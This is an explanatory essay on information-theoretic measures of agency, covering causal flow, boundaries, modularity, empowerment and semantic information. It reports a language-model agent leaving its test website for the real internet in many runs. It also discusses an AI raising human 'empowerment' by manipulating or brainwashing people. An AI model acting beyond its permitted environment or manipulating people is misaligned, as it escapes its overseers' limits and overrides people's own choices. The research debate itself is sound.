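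Janzing and colleagues object to this measure with another exclusive-or example. Let Z be a fair coin, X a copy of Z, and Y the exclusive-or of the two, so that Y is always 0. If the experimenter sets only X, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever value X is given, because Z is random, so the flow from X to Y is 0. If the experimenter also sets Z, the formula draws X only from the values it takes once Z is set. There is only one such value, because X copies Z, so the flow is again 0. But the link from X to Y matters, because without it Y would not always be 0.

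They cut the link instead. Think of it as a wire, and feed the loose end with random values that have X's usual frequencies but no connection to anything else. The strength of the link is the divergence between the system's original probabilities and those after the cut:

strength of X→Y = D(P‖P after the cut)

In the example, Y changes from always being 0 to being a coin toss, so the strength is 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues illustrate the idea with a vaccine that works less well in the elderly, who ask for it more often. Cutting the link corresponds to giving out the same number of doses at random. They prove that the strength is at least the conditional mutual information given Y's other causes, and equals it when the causes are independent.

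The table compares four measures of flow from X to Y, in bits.

| System | Time-delayed mutual information | Transfer entropy | Intrinsic mutual information | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y copies X, a fresh coin toss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y becomes the exclusive-or of X and Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed cycle, each copies the other | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed cycle, each inverts itself | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

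Only the last column is right about influence in all four rows. The intrinsic measure instead captures whether X and Y share information that Y's past does not reveal, and for the exclusive-or they do not.

An intervention also needs a distribution, which specifies how often to set each value. Janzing and colleagues use X's usual frequencies. If a lamp is on exactly when its switch is on, and the switch is on one time in a thousand, this gives a link strength of only 0.011 bits. Setting the switch to both positions equally often would give 1 bit, which is the channel's capacity. They say that their approach measures actual influence, while capacity measures potential influence. They prefer their approach partly because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate.

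The strength of a link also doesn't show where the information came from. If X relays a message from Z, its link to Y is as strong as if X had written the message. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) makes this point about Janzing and colleagues' measure, while accepting that the measure meets all the requirements they set. *How else can we define Information Flow*, which compares definitions for neural circuits, finds that every definition it examines sometimes gives a counterintuitive path for information. So "flow" has no definite value until someone specifies at least a purpose and a set of interventions.

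### Boundaries

Dalcy's suggestion that information flow might help to formalise boundaries already has a fairly direct counterpart. A *Markov blanket*, another of Pearl's terms, is a set of variables B that accounts for all the dependence between an inside V and an outside E:

I(V;E|B) = 0

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others apply Markov blankets to organisms, treating the senses and the organs of action as the blanket. The condition is too strict when applied at a single moment. For example, two people in separate rooms who once read the same novel share information that their current senses and actions don't explain, so those senses and actions don't form a blanket between them.

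Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, gave a definition in 2022 that looks at change over time. He divides the world into an inside V, an active boundary A through which the system acts, a passive boundary P through which the world acts on it, and an environment E. With a prime for the next moment, the leaks are

infiltration = I(V′,A′ ; E | V,A,P)

exfiltration = I(P′,E′ ; V | A,P,E)

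A perfect boundary has neither. Anything that enters through the passive boundary is allowed, so seeing a lion is not infiltration, but a surgeon's knife would be, because it bypasses the senses. The shared novel is no longer a problem, because infiltration counts only what the environment adds to the system's own present state.

Both leaks have the form of a transfer entropy that is also conditioned on the boundary, and they behave like one. Suppose an outside coin toss decides at each step whether to flip a switch inside the system. Infiltration is 1 bit, which seems right because the outside is interfering. The intrinsic measure would give 0 if the switch starts in a random position, so it is the wrong repair for boundaries, even though it suits messages.

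The fixed cycle is more damaging to the measure. If inside and outside copy each other at every step, infiltration is 0 even though the environment overwrites the inside each time. The measure therefore fails the optimisation test, because someone required to keep measured infiltration low could do so by controlling the system so completely that its every state was predictable. An interventional version would detect this control by setting the environment's state directly and observing the inside.

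The usual objection to any such definition is that every physical boundary leaks, since heat passes through walls and gravity passes through everything. A LessWrong writer who tried to find agents in raw data said that the only true physical blanket is the light cone, the limit on how far any influence can have travelled. He answered the objection by saying that a definition can allow up to ε bits of leakage. He also thought that agents need leaky boundaries to learn, but this does not apply to Critch's version, where agents can learn through the passive boundary.

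A tolerance ε is hard to set because a leak of few bits can do great harm, as with the device that very rarely prints its key. A valve with a one-in-a-million chance at each step of letting a fatal poison into a cell has an infiltration of about 0.00002 bits per step. A cell wall that lets in one of four equally likely, harmless temperatures has an infiltration of 2 bits per step. Any tolerance that rules out the valve also rules out the wall, so ε has to depend on what the boundary is supposed to protect.

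The same writer built a program that grouped the variables of simulated agents by mutual information, then tested whether each group had a blanket, within a tolerance. Agents that shared resources tended to merge into one. Separate solar panels that responded to the sun in the same way also tended to merge, and the blanket test confirmed them as a single agent. He came to think it made sense to treat them as one. But shading one panel would not affect the others, which is a good reason to count them separately, and passive observation may never reveal this independence.

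### Modules

A related proposal concerns neural networks, which are programs made of simple units (neurons) whose connections are adjusted by training. A network is called modular if it divides into parts that communicate more within themselves than with each other. The 2022 LessWrong post *What Is The True Name of Modularity?* argues that existing measures of modularity are weak proxies. The most popular, the Q score from graph theory, is based on the weights of the connections, but a large weight carries no information if the neuron it leads to never becomes active.

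Mutual information between two parts doesn't measure information flow either. The post describes a hypothetical network that counts the ducks and the shadows in a picture on two separate tracks. Ducks cast shadows, so the tracks have a lot of mutual information although they never communicate. Conditioning on the picture removes this false signal, but also every true one. The picture determines everything that happens in an ordinary network, so once it is known, no part gives any information about another. Yet if one part works out the prime factors of a number and passes them to a second part, the second has surely received something, even if it already had the number and could in principle have factorised it.

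The proposed solution is to intervene on the network. The first step is to run it on its training data and record how often each part B produces each output. The second is to run it again, replacing B's output with values drawn at those frequencies independently of the current input, and observe another part C. The exchange from B to C is then given by the ordinary formula for mutual information, with P(c|do(b)) in place of P(c|b). This is essentially Ay and Polani's information flow. It is zero for the ducks and shadows, and counts the prime factors as new.

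To measure modularity using exchange, the post suggests considering every way of dividing the network in two. The two sides of the division with the least exchange are the modules, much as integrated information is calculated at the division that loses the least information. The modularity score is the average exchange across all divisions, divided by this minimum. Even 20 neurons can be divided in more than half a million ways, so the post proposes estimating the average from a sample and using a search algorithm to find the minimum. It leaves open how to adjust for very unequal divisions, which have little exchange simply because one side is small.

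The post presents all this as an untested idea, and its measure can miss B's effect on C. Suppose that C outputs the exclusive-or of B's output and an input bit that is equally often 0 and 1. Averaged over inputs, C is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever value B takes, so the measured exchange is 0, even though changing B's output always changes C's. Calculating the exchange for each input separately and then averaging fixes this. It gives 1 bit if B's two outputs are equally common, and agrees with Janzing and colleagues' strength.

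Interventions may also put the network in states that it never reaches in normal use. If a part receives the factors of one number alongside a different number, we might learn little from its response about how it usually works, just as Ay and Polani's flow could depend on combinations that never occurred. Activations (the neurons' outputs) are usually continuous, so the post sorts them into about ten bins, and the choice of bins matters here too.

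In the comments, a reader suggested estimating the "actual distribution" of the activations from samples. One of the post's authors doubted that one exists, because the distribution depends on the inputs somebody chooses. He thought the training data were the most sensible choice, since they are the environment the network was built to operate in. But a score calculated on the training data may not describe the network in general. For example, a network might have a part that reads text in pictures and passes it to the rest. On training data without any text, that part would look like a separate module because it would have nothing to send, but on photographs of street signs it would not. Another commenter suggested comparing the scores on training data with those on random noise. If they were similar, the choice of inputs would matter less.

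## Agency as influence over the future: empowerment

An agent affects what happens next, and empowerment measures how much it could do so. A stone has a clear boundary, but nobody would call it an agent, because it does nothing. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005, when they were looking for a quantity that almost any organism would benefit from increasing. Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) quotes their examples: more sugar gives a bacterium more places it can reach, higher status gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money gives a person more options.

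Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, state the original definition as

empowerment over n steps = max I(A₁ … Aₙ; Oₙ)

Here A₁ … Aₙ are the agent's next n actions, and Oₙ is what it observes after the last of them. Empowerment is therefore the channel capacity from these actions to that observation. Many later researchers use the resulting state of the world instead of the observation.

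### A grid with five moves

Suppose an agent stands on a grid of squares. At each step it can move up, down, left or right, or stay put, and if it walks into a wall it stays where it is. Its actions completely determine its final position, so empowerment is the largest possible entropy of that position, log₂ of the number of reachable squares.

| Position | Steps | Reachable squares | Empowerment (bits) |
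|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 1 | 5 | 2.32 |
| Beside one wall | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| In a corner | 1 | 3 | 1.58 |
| In the open | 2 | 13 | 3.70 |
| In a corner | 2 | 6 | 2.58 |

An agent in the open has 25 possible sequences of two moves, but many of them end on the same square. Moving left then right, for example, has the same result as staying put twice. Empowerment counts the outcomes an agent can tell apart, regardless of how many sequences lead to each.

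Random effects don't add to an agent's empowerment. Suppose a coin toss decides at each step whether a lamp beside the grid is on. An agent in the open now has ten possible outcomes instead of five, but the lamp adds 1 bit both to the entropy of the outcome and to the entropy that remains once the action is known, so the difference between them, which is the empowerment, is still 2.32 bits. Or suppose the agent gets a sixth action, which throws it onto one of 1,000 distant squares at random. The number of reachable squares rises to 1,005, but empowerment rises only to log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, because the agent can't choose where it lands. Noise in the existing moves reduces empowerment. If wind carries the agent to one of the other four squares at random one time in ten, its empowerment in the open falls from 2.32 to 1.65 bits.

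The original definition assumes that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. This matters when it could learn something on the way. Suppose that one of two buttons turns a lamp on and the other turns it off, and that a coin toss after the agent's first step decides which is which. The lamp's final state is the exclusive-or of button and coin, so a sequence fixed in advance has no influence on it, and the original definition gives 0 bits. But an agent that sees the coin can set the lamp as it likes. Abel and colleagues therefore prefer a version that Capdepuy proposed in 2011, which allows the agent to respond to what it sees and maximises the *directed information*:

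Σ I(A₁ … Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁ … Oᵢ₋₁)

This gives 1 bit for the lamp. On the grid, it gives 4.64 bits for two steps in the open instead of 3.70, because the sum includes the agent's influence on where it stands after the first step. Both figures are correct, but 3.70 bits measures influence over the destination, while 4.64 bits measures influence over the whole route.

Empowerment does well on simple cases. Cannell lists experiments in which simulated agents that sought only empowerment, or an approximation to it, moved to the centres of rooms, picked up keys, blocked the path of lava and escaped from predators. In other experiments they learned to walk and run. The formula doesn't specify any of these behaviours, so they are decent evidence that it captures something about agency.

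### Estimating empowerment for language models

Calculating the maximum is hard outside small worlds. With five moves there are already about 95 trillion sequences of 20 steps. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, avoid the search by dropping the maximum. They study agents in which a language model reads a description of its situation and chooses an action, such as a click or a command, and they measure the influence of the actions it actually takes:

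effective empowerment = average of I(action; future state | current state)

= average of log₂ [ P(future | current, action) / P(future | current) ]

The future state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer futures more likely.

The probabilities are still unknown, and counting does not work well with text, because a counter treats "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as two different states. Song and colleagues instead train networks to distinguish the text that really came later in a run from text taken from other runs. The networks produce one score from the current text and the action together, and another from the current text alone. With enough training, each score approximates the logarithm of how much likelier the later text is, given that information, than it is in general. The estimate is the average difference:

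score(future, given current text and action) − score(future, given current text)

The general probability of the future cancels, which gives the log ratio in the definition. Training always leaves some error, so an estimate can be negative even though the true value cannot.

#### Checks on small games

Song and colleagues tested the estimator on two games where they could also calculate effective empowerment directly. One was a five-by-five grid with boxes on it. An agent had very little empowerment when fixed boxes left it only two squares to move between, more when it had an open route, and the most when it could push the boxes. The other was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves disks of different sizes between three rods and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Positions with the disks spread out had more empowerment than positions with all of them on one rod, because they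 allow more moves. The rank correlation between estimated and directly calculated values ranged from 0.80 to 0.94.

Removing the instruction to reason step by step before each move cut the estimate from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, and the agents also performed worse.

It is less clear how well the method handles varied wording. Song and colleagues report a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.127 bits for the Tower of Hanoi after a language model reworded the descriptions, compared with 0.438 for counting. But their appendix gives an average estimate of 0.025 bits for reworded descriptions, when the true average is 0.295. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the two averages differ by 0.270 bits and a root-mean-square error cannot be smaller than the average error over the same states.

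#### Websites and customer service

The more practical tests used WebArena, a set of imitation websites on which agents do tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. Song and colleagues compared estimated empowerment with a reward for success that shrinks as the agent takes more steps. On three of the four sites the rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94, though only four models were tested. On the fourth, a shop, there was no relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices, not navigating the site. Across all 16 combinations of model and site the correlation was 0.39. Simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, reached 0.16 at most. But with only 16 points, chance alone would produce a correlation as strong as 0.39 about one time in seven.

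The choice of reward also matters. These are the results for three of the models on the imitation of Reddit, a discussion site:

| Model | Tasks completed | Reward | Estimated empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 |

OpenAI's o3 completed the most tasks but had the least empowerment. It scored below GPT-4o on reward only because it took longer. On the shopping site, ranking the three models by tasks completed gave the reverse of their ranking by empowerment. These models are old now, but newer ones would not remove the problem, because it is with the measure.

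The fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, did badly on the Reddit tasks but had about as much empowerment as o3 and GPT-4o-mini. In 40 per cent of its runs, it left the imitation site for the real Reddit and other outside pages. Song and colleagues regard its empowerment score as artificially inflated, which is fair if empowerment is meant to measure skill at the task. But a high score would be useful to someone who wants to detect when an agent is going where it shouldn't.

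They also tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. In the airline tasks, empowerment rose with size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did reward. In the retail tasks, empowerment fell with size. All three models failed at least 93 per cent of these tasks, and the smaller ones invented various invalid commands, each of which produced its own error message. These commands therefore gave plenty of information about what followed, even though they achieved nothing.

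The most promising result comes from a test in which Song and colleagues changed one site so that agents had to find a username and password on another page and log in by hand. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. The estimator was given no indication that logging in mattered, so it might help people notice when an agent gains control of something, even if they haven't listed such events in advance.

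### Experts and notepads

Dropping the maximum has an awkward consequence. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either variable, so

I(action; future | state) ≤ H(action | state)

An expert who always makes the same best move in each position scores zero, because the entropy on the right-hand side is zero. A weaker player who sometimes varies the move scores higher.

Song and colleagues partly avoid this by giving their agents many different goals, so that even an expert does different things in the same position. But the score then depends on which goals were chosen. It also can't distinguish an agent that follows its instructions from one that ignores them. Suppose a hall has four doors, and on each run the agent is told to go through a randomly chosen one. An agent that always obeys has 2 bits of effective empowerment over which room it ends up in, and so does an agent that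 picks a door at random.

Song and colleagues also rely on a theorem, adapted from earlier work, that links effective empowerment to reward. If rewards are spread evenly over the possible states, and the agent takes better actions more often than worse ones, the square root of its empowerment is, in the long run, at most a constant times its average reward. High empowerment therefore guarantees some reward, but an agent with low empowerment need not have low reward, as the expert shows. The constant grows as the agent becomes more reliable at choosing the best action, so the guarantee is weakest for the best agents. The theorem's definition of reward also includes a bonus for unpredictable actions.

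The original definition doesn't have this problem, because it takes the maximum over everything the agent could do. But for the same reason, it reveals little about the agent's mind. A chess grandmaster, a beginner and a machine that picks legal moves at random all have the same empowerment when they face the same position. Cannell points out that some fairly short sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. You are physically able to type it, so under this definition the money is practically yours already, although you could never work out what to type. He suggests counting only the actions an agent could feasibly compute, which would require a realistic model of how it thinks.

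Empowerment doesn't account for how much outcomes matter. Suppose an agent is locked in a single square with a notepad and can write a 0 or a 1 at each step. After 100 steps it can have produced any of 2¹⁰⁰ different pages, so its empowerment is 100 bits. An agent that walks freely on an unlimited grid can reach 20,201 squares in 100 steps, which gives it only 14.3 bits. By this measure, the locked-in agent has about seven times as much influence over the future as the free one. A president's decision whether to start a war counts for at most 1 bit, because it has only two options.

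Cannell mentions a similar weakness in the version based on observations. In a world made of text, a command that repeats the agent's words gives it enormous empowerment, and in a three-dimensional world a mirror does much the same. His remedy is to use the state of the world instead of the agent's observations. That may help with the mirror, but it doesn't help with the notepad, because the marks on a notepad are part of the state of the world.

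Empowerment therefore fails the optimisation test. An engineer told to maximise an agent's empowerment could leave the agent locked up and give it more paper. The invalid commands in the retail tasks are a real example of the same failure. Excluding trivial outcomes requires deciding which outcomes matter and to whom, and Shannon's quantities don't specify either. Measures based on survival or goals are attempts to specify them.

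### Where the agent ends

One might object that the notepad is part of the prisoner, as a diary is arguably part of its owner's memory. In that case, writing on it has no effect on the outside world, and the prisoner's empowerment falls from 100 bits to 0. This drop comes entirely from where we draw the line between agent and environment, without any physical change.

Empowerment also depends on what the agent observes and what we count as an action. An agent in the open that can see only its column of the grid has a one-step empowerment of 1.58 bits, not 2.32, if we measure its influence on its observations rather than its position. If we instead treat two moves as one action, its one-step empowerment is 3.70 bits. A robot's actions could be the voltages sent to its motors or instructions such as "pick up the cup", and the two descriptions will usually give different values. One of Cannell's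 readers asked how somebody should spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle, and had no idea. The question is hard to answer without deciding what counts as an action for a turtle.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, also from 2025, Abel and several of the same colleagues argue that agency in general can be measured only relative to a frame of reference, because properties such as having a boundary and being the source of one's own actions already depend on how somebody divides up the world. This resembles the earlier finding that a leak has no definite size until one specifies the attacker. But facts about the threat can guide the choice of attacker, whereas it is less obvious what could make one boundary around an agent the right one.

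#### Plasticity

An agent also has to respond to the world. Abel and colleagues call this capacity *plasticity* and measure it by the directed information in the other direction, from observations to actions. A machine that plays the same recording whatever happens around it has no plasticity.

"Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment" shows that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. The paper defines an agent as a rule that produces an action from the history so far, and an environment as a rule that produces an observation from that history. Swapping the words "action" and "observation" therefore turns every agent into an environment. The environment's influence on the agent is both the agent's plasticity and the environment's empowerment.

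The two capacities can also compete. The mutual information between a whole sequence of actions and a whole sequence of observations splits exactly into two parts:

I(actions; observations) = directed information from actions to observations + directed information from observations to actions

Suppose an agent and its environment exchange one binary digit each way in each of 100 rounds. The left-hand side is then at most 100 bits. If the agent acts at random and the environment copies each action back, all 100 bits measure the agent's influence on the environment. If the environment tosses a coin each round and the agent copies the result in the next round, 99 bits measure the environment's influence on the agent. No agent can have close to 100 bits of both in the same run, so an agent's designer may have to trade responsiveness against control.

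Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. An agent plausibly needs both, but their own theorem shows that having both is not enough. If a system has plasticity and empowerment relative to its environment, then the environment also has both relative to the system. The definition would therefore make a notepad an agent if someone writes in it and sometimes acts on what they wrote. It describes two-way influence well but can't identify which side is the agent.

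### Should an AI system maximise human empowerment?

Cannell proposes empowerment as a goal for AI. His argument starts from *instrumental convergence*, the claim that almost any long-term goal gives an agent reason to seek the same things, such as knowledge, wealth and staying alive. If so, an AI system can help people by increasing their empowerment, which they can use for whatever they want, without learning the details of what they value. He adds that a selfish AI system would need a good approximation to its own empowerment anyway. A helpful system could apply the same method to people's empowerment, so he thinks any technical objection to the helpful system would also apply to the selfish one.

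He cites an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant on a grid tried to maximise the number of states that another agent could reach. Without any information about the other agent's goal, the assistant opened a door for that agent and moved out of its way. But when the assistant planned only a few steps ahead, it blocked the entrance to a narrow tunnel with the other agent's reward at the end, because an agent in a tunnel has fewer options.

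Cannell's readers raised a more general form of this problem. People gather options to use them, and using one often means giving up others. An AI system that maximised your empowerment would have you save money and never spend it. It would discourage activities that confine you, such as a trip in a submarine or a protest in which you have yourself tied to a tree. One reader pointed to a study in which an AI copilot helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot kept the craft hovering, because a craft has more options in the air than on the ground.

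Cannell replied that the game was too short to be a fair test. If fuel were limited and life went on for years after the landing, landing safely would keep the most options open. But he agreed that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people want, and said this was why his title included "almost". An AI system would have to learn people's short-term wishes in some other way. The reader answered that nobody knows where to draw the line between short term and long term, and that the system would be short-sighted if the line were too near and would never let anybody spend anything if it were too far off.

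This exchange seems to favour the critics. If instrumental convergence is true, people with different goals will want similar things for a while. But their values differ on what they should eventually do with those things, and instrumental convergence can't settle that. Cannell expects the values that depart most from empowerment to be the most likely to change as humanity develops. Another reader replied that those values determine what kind of future we get, so we care a great deal about how they change.

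#### Byrnes's argument

The same reader asked Cannell to compare two things an AI system could do on a Monday. It could accumulate resources and give them to a person on Tuesday, or it could brainwash the person into being better at accumulating resources from Tuesday on. Both raise the person's empowerment. Cannell answered that an AI system more capable than people would find it more effective to produce the wealth itself. That may be true, but it makes efficiency the only reason to help the person rather than brainwash them.

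Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that this difficulty affects a family of concepts, including agency, manipulation and corrigibility (an AI system's readiness to let people correct it). He guesses that none of them has a true name (Wentworth's term), or at least none useful for AI alignment.

Byrnes starts from the ordinary intuition that a person's will is uncaused. On this view, people are empowered when they get what they want, and manipulated when their actions trace back to someone else's will. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we feel that Bob really pressed it. But human desires do have causes, including hormones, upbringing and conversations. The better an observer can predict how a person will respond to each possible remark, the harder it is to say which remarks leave the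 person's will alone. Byrnes expects that a very capable AI system would understand people this well, and that a wish not to manipulate them would then constrain it very little. He also thinks that people often call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't.

The mathematical definition contains something like the picture that Byrnes describes, even though it has no term for free will. It takes the maximum over all probability distributions of the actions, as if the agent could pick any of them and nothing had caused the choice. It also makes no difference where the agent's desires came from. An agent in the open has 2.32 bits of empowerment on the grid whether it chose its destination itself or somebody brainwashed it into going there. If "empowering people" is supposed to exclude brainwashing them, the formula gives the wrong answer in a clear case.

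Byrnes considers several repairs. One is to forbid an AI system to change what people want from what they would have wanted if it had done nothing, but telling someone a plain fact can do that. Another is to require the system not to care what people end up believing, but he doubts that anyone can explain a difficult new idea without caring whether the listener understands it. A third, which Abram Demski calls "Vingean agency", identifies an agent as something whose results are easier to predict than its methods. This doesn't help either, because a person brainwashed into wanting paperclips may pursue them with great ingenuity.

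He also doubts that an AI system could learn what empowerment means from its own case and then apply the idea to people. A system that wants paperclips has a simple reason to protect that desire, because if it stopped wanting paperclips there would be fewer of them. People are often still working out what they want, and they dislike manipulation partly because it interferes with this process.

#### Replies

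Cannell replied that he had meant something different. He thinks self-empowerment is a natural general-purpose objective for training an agent, but agrees that by itself it would produce a dangerous one. He also accepted that an AI system trying to maximise human empowerment might sometimes do so best by manipulating people. He thinks every approach to alignment faces this trade-off, as parents do with children. This is a significant concession, because empowerment was attractive for sparing us from having to specify such things.

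Other readers thought Byrnes relied too heavily on free will. One pointed out that engineers can describe a system as controlling for something, as a thermostat controls for temperature, without supposing that its behaviour is uncaused. Another defined deception in ordinary causal terms, as communicating falsehoods or half-truths that predictably give someone false beliefs, which that person then acts on in a way that serves the deceiver. Byrnes answered that he had discussed free will mainly to show that a true name for manipulation might not exist, and that his case rested on the failure of the alternatives. The definition of deception seems sound, but the hard cases are those where an AI system changes someone's desires by telling the truth selectively.

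Wentworth argued that a true name for non-manipulation exists. A general problem-solver breaks problems into smaller ones and hands each to a part of itself. A part could often do better at its own task by taking over the others, but a mind whose parts did this constantly would get nothing done. Any working general intelligence must therefore have some way to stop its parts from overwriting one another's goals, and he guessed that different minds would arrive at similar solutions. He admitted that the argument doesn't show what the solution is. Byrnes doubted that the brain has such separate parts, and thought that the larger goal stays in the background while a person works on a smaller one. Even if Wentworth is right, such a solution might not carry over to an AI system advising people who have yet to decide what they want, because the parts of a mind all serve a goal that the whole already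 has.

One reader suggested replacing "manipulation" with "legitimacy". On this view, a change of opinion is legitimate if the person, beforehand, would trust the later opinion more than the present one. Most people would trust what they will think after studying a subject, but not what they will think after trying heroin, even though they know they would want more. Legitimacy handles brainwashing better than empowerment does because it depends on how the new desire arose. However, the reader expects that a full account of which changes are legitimate would be as complicated as human values themselves.

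## Agency as self-maintenance and goal pursuit

The formula for empowerment has no term for how much each outcome matters, so an agent locked up with a notepad has a lot of empowerment. One way to add such a term is to assume that every agent needs to keep existing, and to count only what affects whether it does. Another is to specify a goal and measure how well the agent pursues it.

### Information that keeps a system in existence

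In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) define semantic information as the information about its surroundings that a system needs in order to keep existing. Information is therefore meaningful only if the system would fare differently without it. In the earlier definition, where a symbol's meaning was a causal state, the observer had nothing to gain or lose from that meaning. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition has four steps.

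1. Choose a system, an environment, a timescale and a probability distribution over their starting states.
2. Choose a viability function V, which measures how far the system still exists at the end. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of the system's final entropy.
3. Scramble the correlations by pairing systems with environments at random, then run everything forward as before. The loss of viability is the *value of information*.
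4. Scramble only partly, by merging environments that the system could previously tell apart. Find the merger that leaves viability unchanged while preserving the least information. The information it preserves is the semantic information.

Let X₀ and Y₀ be the starting states of the system and the environment, and let φ be a function that gives merged environments the same label. Then

value of information = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

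semantic information = min I(X₀; φ(Y₀)), over all φ that leave V unchanged

Entropy matters for survival because far more arrangements of an organism's atoms are dead than alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that only about one in 2 to the power of 46 million arrangements of an *E. coli* bacterium's atoms is alive. They prove that a system with high entropy cannot have a high probability of being in any small set of states. For example, if a system has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and can function in only 2¹⁰ of them, an entropy of 55 bits limits its chance of functioning to about one half. But low entropy does not guarantee survival. They point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a person who turned into a rhinoceros would lose no viability by this measure.

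#### The foraging example

In their worked example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five squares, and food is equally likely to be on any of them. The agent starts with correct information about where the food is, walks towards it, and eats as soon as it is within one square of the food. If the agent has not eaten after five steps, it dies.

The agent has log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information about the food. But if the food is on one of the middle three squares, the agent can eat at once, so it doesn't need to know which. It only has to distinguish "far left", "near" and "far right", which have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. These three cases have an entropy of 1.37 bits, which is the semantic information. The other 0.95 bits don't affect the agent's survival.

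The value of information is 22.1 bits because an agent with scrambled information heads for a random square and misses the food about a quarter of the time, and the model assigns an entropy of 100 bits to being dead. If Kolchinsky and Wolpert had chosen 1,000 bits instead, the value would have been about ten times as high, but the semantic information would still have been 1.37 bits.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also tried an agent that walks away from where it believes the food to be. It has the same 1.37 bits of semantic information, but the value of that information is −13.7 bits, because this agent would do better with random beliefs. They count the negative value as an advantage of the theory, since philosophers have long wanted an account of meaning that allows for misrepresentation. One needs both numbers, because the amount of semantic information does not depend on whether the information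 helps or harms the system.

Information can help an agent gain far more energy than it takes to acquire. Acquiring one bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, according to the physics that Kolchinsky and Wolpert use. If that bit identifies which of two places holds a hamburger containing a million joules, the agent gains half a million joules more on average than it would by guessing. In principle, that extra energy is enough to lower the agent's entropy by about 10²⁶ bits.

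#### Rocks, hurricanes and devices with codes

Kolchinsky and Wolpert use three natural cases to show how the value of information differs between systems. Swapping rocks between fields leaves them about as likely to be intact a year later, so a rock's information about its field has almost no value. A hurricane is a harder case because, like an organism, it needs a constant supply of energy, which it gets from heat flowing from warm sea to cold air. But swapping hurricanes between equally warm seas leaves them in much the same condition an hour later, so the value is again low. A bird that has hidden food for the winter can't find its stores if it is moved to another forest, and is more likely to die within the year, so its information about its own forest has more value.

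These are the right answers, but they concern the value of information. The amount of semantic information is less dependable, because it includes any information whose loss would change viability at all. Suppose a rock's minerals give 3 bits of information about which field it lies in, and each mineral lasts very slightly longer in its own field's soil. All 3 bits may then count as semantic, even if losing them would change viability by only a billionth of a bit. Kolchinsky and Wolpert rounded viability to five decimal places to avoid numerical errors, and this would reduce the rock's semantic information to zero. But the amount then depends on the rounding, much as the statistical complexity C depended on how small a difference the analyst ignored.

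Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information, and that one could find agents by searching for the parts of the world that have the most. Such a search could pick out odd things, such as a hypothetical sealed device that bursts into a cloud of gas unless the 1,000-bit code inside it matches a code in the wall. The device needs every bit to survive, so it has 1,000 bits of semantic information, compared with 1.37 for the forager. Elsewhere they say more cautiously that a high level of semantic information is necessary for life but perhaps not sufficient.

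They also define *observed* semantic information, which starts from the transfer entropy between environment and system rather than the information the system has at the outset. This is 0 for the device, whose code never changes, but an engineer could raise it again by sending the device a new code every second. It also shares transfer entropy's usual weakness in regular surroundings. For example, if a crab moves up and down the beach with the tide, its present position may already reveal what the tide will do next. Its observed semantic information about the tide is then 0, even if it would die without following the water.

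The scientist still chooses the viability function. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reply that they are not imposing an arbitrary goal, because a system has to exist to achieve almost anything else. That is mostly true, but a honeybee that stings a bear to defend its hive usually dies. Information that a bear is near therefore has negative value for the bee, though it may have positive value for the colony. Semantic information captures one part of agency, a system's stake in its own survival, and only for whatever the scientist has chosen as the system.

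### Autonomy and individuality

A system may also seem like an agent because its own past, and not its surroundings, determines what it does next. Let S and E be the present states of the system and its environment, and let S′ be the system's next state. There are two obvious measures of this:

A* = I(S′;S)

A = I(S′;S|E)

Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues proposed both measures, A and A*, in a working paper that became *Autonomy* (2008). They recommend A, which is conditioned on the environment's whole history, for a system that can't influence its environment, because regularities the environment imposes shouldn't count as autonomy. They recommend A* for a system that fully controls its environment, because conditioning on the environment would remove the system's own influence.

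Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, use the same measures to look for individuals in biology without assuming in advance that they must be cells or organisms. An ant colony might qualify, for example. They relate the measures by splitting the information that S and E together give about S′ in two ways:

I(S′;S,E) = A* + I(S′;E|S) = A + I(S′;E)

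The term I(S′;E|S) is the *non-closure*, the new information that enters from outside. The revised version of *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) calls A* "organismal" individuality and A "colonial" individuality. The values below are in bits.

| System | A* | A | Non-closure |
|---|---|---|---|
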